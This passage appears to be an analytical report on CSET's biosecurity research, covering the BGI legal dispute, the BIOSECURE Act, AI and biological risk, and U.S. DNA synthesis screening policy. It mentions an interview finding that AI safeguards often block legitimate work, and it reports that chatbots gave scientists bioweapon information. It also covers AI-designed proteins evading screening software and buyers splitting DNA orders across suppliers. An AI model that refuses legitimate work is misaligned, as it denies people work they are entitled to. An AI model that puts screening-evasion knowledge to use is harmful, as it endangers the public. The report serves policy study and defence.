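Puglisi made the letters public on September 19, 2024, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Much of her testimony criticised Georgetown. She said the university had promised support and then refused to indemnify her against the cost of her defence. She also described "scathing opposition" to the report within CSET, even though five outside reviewers had read it and a fact-checker had found no problems. She said colleagues had called some of her points a "dog-whistle" and had asked her to remove criticism of Western financial databases that CSET used in other work. She found the internal comments remarkably similar to the companies' objections.

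She also complained that Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, had given her email address to a Chinese official in September 2023, while she was finishing the report. A diplomat at the Chinese embassy then wrote to her to criticise her earlier testimony to the US Senate and the Canadian House of Commons.

Murdick disputed the claim that Georgetown had withheld support. In a LinkedIn post after the hearing, he wrote that CSET and Georgetown stood fully behind the report and would defend its authors in court. According to National Review, he said that Puglisi had declined the university's offer of a lawyer and hired her own, and that the offer remained open. He defended CSET's internal reviews as difficult but essential.

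The two accounts are compatible. Georgetown was offering its own lawyers, and Puglisi seems to have wanted it to pay for hers. A university's lawyers also have to protect the university, so a researcher may want a separate lawyer and expect the university to pay. Puglisi's suspicion about the internal reviewers is much weaker, because the ownership figures have obvious problems that a careful colleague and a hostile lawyer could have found independently.

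Members of both parties sided with Puglisi, and she testified that she believed the committee had written to Georgetown on her behalf. Another witness, Jill Goldenziel, a law professor at the National Defense University, cautioned that many lawsuits by Chinese businesses might be ordinary litigation and said more research was needed on whether the Chinese government was behind them, according to the transcript, *How the CCP Uses the Law to Silence Critics* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024).

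Murdick said CSET reviewed the report again after the letters and found nothing to contradict its findings or conclusions. By February 2025, BGI had taken no legal action against Puglisi, according to *Chinese Companies Use Legal Threats to Halt Foreign Research* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times article. BGI was still complaining of "numerous mistakes" in the report.

### The BIOSECURE Act

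The BIOSECURE Act restricts federal money from reaching certain foreign biotechnology companies. Senators introduced the first version in December 2023 and House members introduced theirs in January 2024, more than three months before CSET published its report. Both versions named BGI and MGI. According to OODA Loop's *Chinese Biotech Firms’ Divergent Responses to U.S. Sanctions*, the Commerce Department had already put BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List in 2020, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The Pentagon had also named BGI as a Chinese military company before the report came out.

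The House passed a revised bill in September 2024, ten days before Puglisi testified. Congress then left it out of that year's defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. A new version passed as section 851 of the fiscal 2026 act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025.

The final text names no companies. It bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", and from contracting with anyone who would use such equipment or services to carry out the contract. Similar limits apply to federal grants and loans. Companies of concern include biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and others that the White House's Office of Management and Budget identifies. BGI and MGI were on the Pentagon's January 2025 list, so the law applies to them.

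The restrictions will not bind contractors until 2028 if officials use all the time the law allows. The budget office has until December 18, 2026, to publish its list. It then has 180 days to issue guidance, and regulators have another year to rewrite the procurement rules.

Given this chronology, the report cannot have prompted the Act, though it may have helped the Act's supporters. At the September hearing, Puglisi called her findings central to the debate over the bill, and Representative Dan Newhouse linked her testimony to the House vote. But the House had already voted, and no member quoted the report's ownership figures, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The final law also covers BGI and MGI through the Pentagon's list, so it does not need CSET's analysis to include them. CSET's research could have helped the Pentagon decide to add MGI in January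 2025, but Congress had singled out MGI a year earlier.

Dropping the company names fits Puglisi's advice to address China's system instead of one company at a time. A simpler explanation, however, is that some members of Congress had objected to naming companies in law without a process for choosing them.

The NSCEB, the commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, is a more likely route for CSET's influence. Puglisi was already a senior adviser to the commission when she testified. The commission's main report, published in April 2025, urged Congress to stop companies that work with national security agencies and the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers. It is unclear whether the BGI report was among the CSET works that the commission cited in 2024. By 2025, the proposed ban was more than a year old and had passed the House, so the commission had little need for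 CSET to suggest it.

### Capacity at home

The BGI report was partly about American weaknesses. CSET noted that the United States depended on China for laboratory supplies and some medicines, including antibiotics. Restricting Chinese suppliers does little good if nobody else can replace them. CSET also called for a detailed survey of the workers and supply chains that biotechnology needs.

CSET also addressed that problem in its report on vaccine manufacturing and in an August 2025 study of apprenticeships as a way to train people for jobs in drug manufacturing. These subjects attract less attention than BGI and its military ties, but a shortage of trained technicians could limit American production whatever Congress does about the company.

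In a report on Chinese medical AI, also published in May 2024, CSET combined the two concerns, arguing that China's large collections of biological data could give it an economic and strategic advantage in medical AI. CSET also considered how the United States could stay competitive. The argument depends on what China does with its data, so CSET did not need to settle the difficult question of who controls BGI.

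## How AI changes biological risk

In July 2023, AI leaders warned Congress that the technology could help people make biological weapons. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, included several measures against this danger. In December CSET published Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer that tried to separate the risks AI adds from those that already existed.

### Novices, scientists and their tools

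Batalis thought the effect of AI on biological risk depended on who was using it, what they wanted to make and which tool they had. She compared novices with trained scientists, known pathogens and toxins with new or modified ones, and chatbots with *biological design tools*, specialised software that predicts or designs biological molecules or systems.

| | Without AI | With a chatbot | With a design tool |
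|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Can find information, mostly about known agents | Gathers information more easily, but perhaps no better than with a search engine | Unlikely to use one successfully |
| Trained scientist | Can make known agents and modify them | Does routine tasks faster, with no fundamental change in ability | May design more dangerous agents, or ones that evade screening |

Her main conclusion was that even non-experts could already cause biological harm without AI. As evidence, she pointed to how widely schools and websites teach basic biology. More than 237,000 American students took the Advanced Placement biology exam in 2022, and over 75,000 people have competed in iGEM, an international synthetic biology contest. Scientific papers also describe methods in detail so that other researchers can repeat them.

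This evidence shows that information is easy to find, but not that a non-expert could use it to make a weapon. Batalis acknowledged that making a biological agent takes many steps and that a lack of laboratory practice could stop a non-expert. Her claim about non-experts is therefore stronger than her evidence for it. The claim about trained scientists is much better supported, since they routinely alter pathogens.

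Batalis also argued that policymakers should say which scenario they want to prevent before choosing a remedy. For example, conditions on federal research grants can reduce accidents in the laboratories that receive the money, but they will do little about a lone attacker, who is unlikely to apply for a grant. She added that an AI-generated design is harmless until someone makes it, so rules on physical experiments can also reduce the risk from AI. She thought those rules needed a clearer definition of dangerous research.

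Batalis assessed only the tools available in the autumn of 2023 and said she had not considered what more capable ones might do, so citing her explainer as a judgement on current AI is a misuse of it.

### Two routes to harm

A year later, Batalis turned the advice about scenarios into a toolkit for policymakers in *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024). She described two routes to harm, deliberate misuse and an accident during legitimate research. Both begin with planning, when someone develops an idea, gathers information and perhaps designs a new agent. Physical work follows, when they obtain materials, handle the agent and release it, on purpose or by mistake.

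Some safeguards apply to both deliberate attacks and accidents. Limits on what AI models will answer apply during planning, and checks on sales of sensitive materials apply at the start of the physical work. Others apply to only one. Better intelligence may help catch an attacker before a release, and biosafety training helps researchers who want to avoid accidents. Preparing for pandemics helps whatever the cause of an outbreak.

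Batalis used this scheme to look for gaps in federal oversight. The most important concerns research that the government does not fund, as her summary of the rules in December 2024 shows:

| Federal rule or guidance | Did it bind a privately funded laboratory? |
|---|---|
| NIH guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material | Generally not |
| Policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens | No |
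| Framework for screening synthetic DNA orders | No |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Yes, if the laboratory held a listed pathogen or toxin |
| Federal biosafety manual | No, it is guidance |

A company that used its own money to make a pathogen more transmissible had to register with the government if the pathogen was on the select agent list. Otherwise, none of these rules required a federal review, and the company could buy DNA from a supplier that did not screen orders. The reporting requirement in the 2026 gain-of-function policy does not apply to companies that receive no federal money.

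Batalis suggested that private funders review the safety of the work they pay for and require grantees to follow the biosafety manual. She also wrote that new oversight would be needed to regulate research without federal funding, but she did not draft a rule. The toolkit has the same weakness elsewhere, as it collects many experts' proposals and explains the difficulties with each but does not rank them or estimate their costs. Batalis again asked for a clear definition of dangerous outcomes without providing one.

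She took a more practical view of lists of dangerous pathogens than CSET had in its 2023 survey of pathogen research. She wrote that these lists are always incomplete, but that an imperfect one still reduces risk compared with no oversight.

The attention to accidents is still warranted. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, has since argued in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that AI will increase the amount of biological work and the number of inexperienced people doing it. Most of them will mean no harm, but they may have more accidents.

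### DNA orders and ordinary research

Scientists routinely order custom DNA from companies. *DNA synthesis screening* means that these companies check what customers are ordering and who they are. It matters for AI policy because turning a computer design into a physical agent usually requires such an order or a machine that makes DNA.

In *Safeguarding Mail-Order DNA Synthesis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Batalis, Schuerger and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to make screening of DNA orders mandatory as soon as possible, but warned that biological design tools would make screening less effective over time. Many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they could miss an unfamiliar sequence that a design tool produced with the same function. The warning was a forecast based on the researchers' experience in the field, and they ran no experiment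 to test it.

CSET's April 2025 study of how biologists use AI, *Exploring AI Methods in Biology Research*, analysed more than 29,000 papers published since 2010 in ten areas of biology. The most frequently mentioned tasks were classification, diagnosis and segmentation (dividing an image into meaningful parts). Much of this work is sorting data and reading medical scans or microscope images.

The result helps correct the idea that AI in biology is mainly about designing new organisms. But virology was not among the ten areas, and a count going back to 2010 gives little weight to the newest tools. People planning an attack also would not publish their work. The study describes the beneficial research that a broad restriction might disrupt, but it cannot be used to estimate the risk of misuse.

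### What the evidence since 2023 has changed

Batalis wrote that it was unclear whether chatbots helped novices more than an internet search did. Researchers have since tested this directly, and the answer depends on whether the task is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on difficult computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Experts had attempted four of the problem sets using only the internet, and the novices with AI outperformed them on three.

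In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, with or without AI. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the full set of core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the group using the internet without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

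The laboratory trial supports Batalis's view that practical skill is a separate barrier, but it tested models from mid-2025 and is already out of date. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) report in *Biosecurity Strategy* that by October 2026, AI models could outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. This is more worrying than a high exam score, because beginners lack troubleshooting knowledge and textbooks teach it badly.

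A model's good answers on these tests do not guarantee that a beginner could carry out the work. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examined how far such tests fall short of measuring real danger. Even an open letter calling for stricter rules, GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, described the evidence about present threats as "genuinely mixed", while warning that the models were improving rapidly.

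AI companies have taken precautions while the risk remains uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, also as a precaution. Companies have since limited access to some models, including GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, because they fear misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Batalis commented on these restrictions in TIME, according to CSET.

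These decisions are evidence of what developers fear, and developers know their models well, but the decisions do not measure how much an attacker would gain. Safeguards also do not always work. In April 2026, The New York Times reported that chatbots had told scientists how to make biological weapons, according to *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* (2026).

The explainer is most clearly out of date on design tools. In 2023 these required both scientific and programming expertise, and Batalis judged that chatbots were not yet good enough to operate them for a beginner. She described how a chatbot might later take a request in plain language, run the right tool and explain the result. Much of this now exists. Researchers can give an AI agent general instructions and let it write the code and run the tools, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat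 Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Interviews for the report also suggested that safeguards often block legitimate work. A novice would still have to recognise a good design and make it in a laboratory.

The forecast about screening was right. Microsoft researchers led a study, published in *Science* in October 2025, of whether AI-designed proteins could evade screening software. Integrated DNA Technologies, a DNA manufacturer, took part. Existing software missed many redesigned versions of harmful proteins, but updates raised detection to about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve along with the design tools, but only if companies keep testing and updating it.

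Batalis was right that trained scientists could already do harm without AI, that design tools could undermine screening, and that practical skill mattered. Her judgement that novices could not use design tools is out of date. Her view that chatbots merely save experts time is probably out of date too, since the best models can now provide information about laboratory work that many experts lack.

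Batalis and Venkatram have kept writing about these problems, mostly in shorter pieces. Their op-ed on screening, *How to stop bioterrorists from buying dangerous DNA*, appeared in April 2025. In December 2025, they called for stronger and more adaptable safeguards in *Use all the tools of the trade*. Batalis also contributed to *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that urges scientists to adopt AI deliberately instead of haphazardly.

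### CSET's advice and the rules on synthetic DNA

Biden's order made screening a condition of federal research funding. Batalis and Venkatram welcomed this in CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, published 17 days after the order, too late to have shaped it. They pointed out that the condition would not affect lone attackers and that screening every order would require legislation. They also asked whether the rules would cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in scientists' own laboratories.

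The White House published the details in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. In June, CSET held a webinar on the order's progress, *Assessing the AIxBio Policy Landscape*, with Matthew Walsh. Walsh was a fellow at the NSCEB, the commission that advises Congress on biotechnology. He had co-written the paper on DNA orders and reviewed the explainer, and he later reviewed the toolkit. CSET's biology team therefore had a close working link to the commission, which is better evidence of access than a single briefing would be.

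CSET also answered a request for information from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. In its response, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, CSET referred the institute to the toolkit. The institute had no power to regulate, however, and the Trump administration renamed and reorganised it in June 2025.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. In May he ordered officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* noted that this left the framework's status uncertain. CSET had sent recommendations to the White House for its AI Action Plan, which was published that July. The plan warned that AI could help malicious actors make pathogens. It called for federally funded institutions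 to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for this to be enforced rather than left to voluntary assurances.

This was compatible with CSET's advice, but screening had many other supporters. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributed the policy's momentum to security concerns in both parties, industry support, and biosecurity incidents. The plan also continued to rely on federal funding for enforcement, although CSET had repeatedly warned that this would miss some people.

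The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from officially approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply by October 2027.

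Biosecurity experts said the policy was an improvement but left gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford praised the move from voluntary screening to verified compliance, but doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had enough money to oversee it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that buyers could still divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the paper on DNA orders with Batalis, worried about the synthesisers already in laboratories, because the policy covers only new ones.

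The largest gap, which Batalis and Venkatram identified in 2023, is that researchers without federal money can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Experts estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill with screening provisions, which *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026) describes as incomplete. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI urged Congress to close the gap, which it has not yet done.

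ARI (2026) cited CSET's post on Biden's order in a January brief on gene synthesis, the only documented use of CSET's work in this campaign. The citation shows that advocates found the analysis useful, but not that it changed a lawmaker's mind.

### The charge that Open Philanthropy inflated the risk

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network was drawing Washington's attention away from AI's existing harms and towards speculative disasters, and that the resulting rules could benefit the largest AI companies. In December, it reported that RAND, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy also funded and that Jason Matheny now led, had played a key role in Biden's order.

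*Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, defends open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. It argues that calls to restrict open models over biological risk rested on a small group of studies, many of them linked to Open Philanthropy's funding. Most of these studies had not tested whether a chatbot was more useful than an ordinary internet search, so they could not show that AI had increased the danger.

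Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' work. Some of the criticised research was explicitly about future models, so testing the chatbots of 2023 could not settle whether it was right. Sharing a funder also doesn't prove that a finding is wrong. But none of this fully answers 1a3orn's point about missing comparisons, which was a fair criticism of the evidence at the time.

The charge does not fit CSET's work on biology well. A month after 1a3orn's essay, Batalis cited an early study of chatbots and pandemic pathogens, but immediately added that the chatbots' advantage over an internet search was unclear. She also warned that focusing on AI could distract from older gaps in biosecurity. In the toolkit, she noted that a ban on open models would burden academic scientists, who often lack the money to run a secure service.

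CSET supported safeguards on AI models as one measure among many, and its attention to the subject may have helped keep AI biorisk on Washington's agenda. It is therefore reasonable to worry that Open Philanthropy influenced the choice of subject. But the explainer would not have served a funder that wanted alarming conclusions, because it stressed how much harm was already possible without AI and made no forecast about more capable tools.
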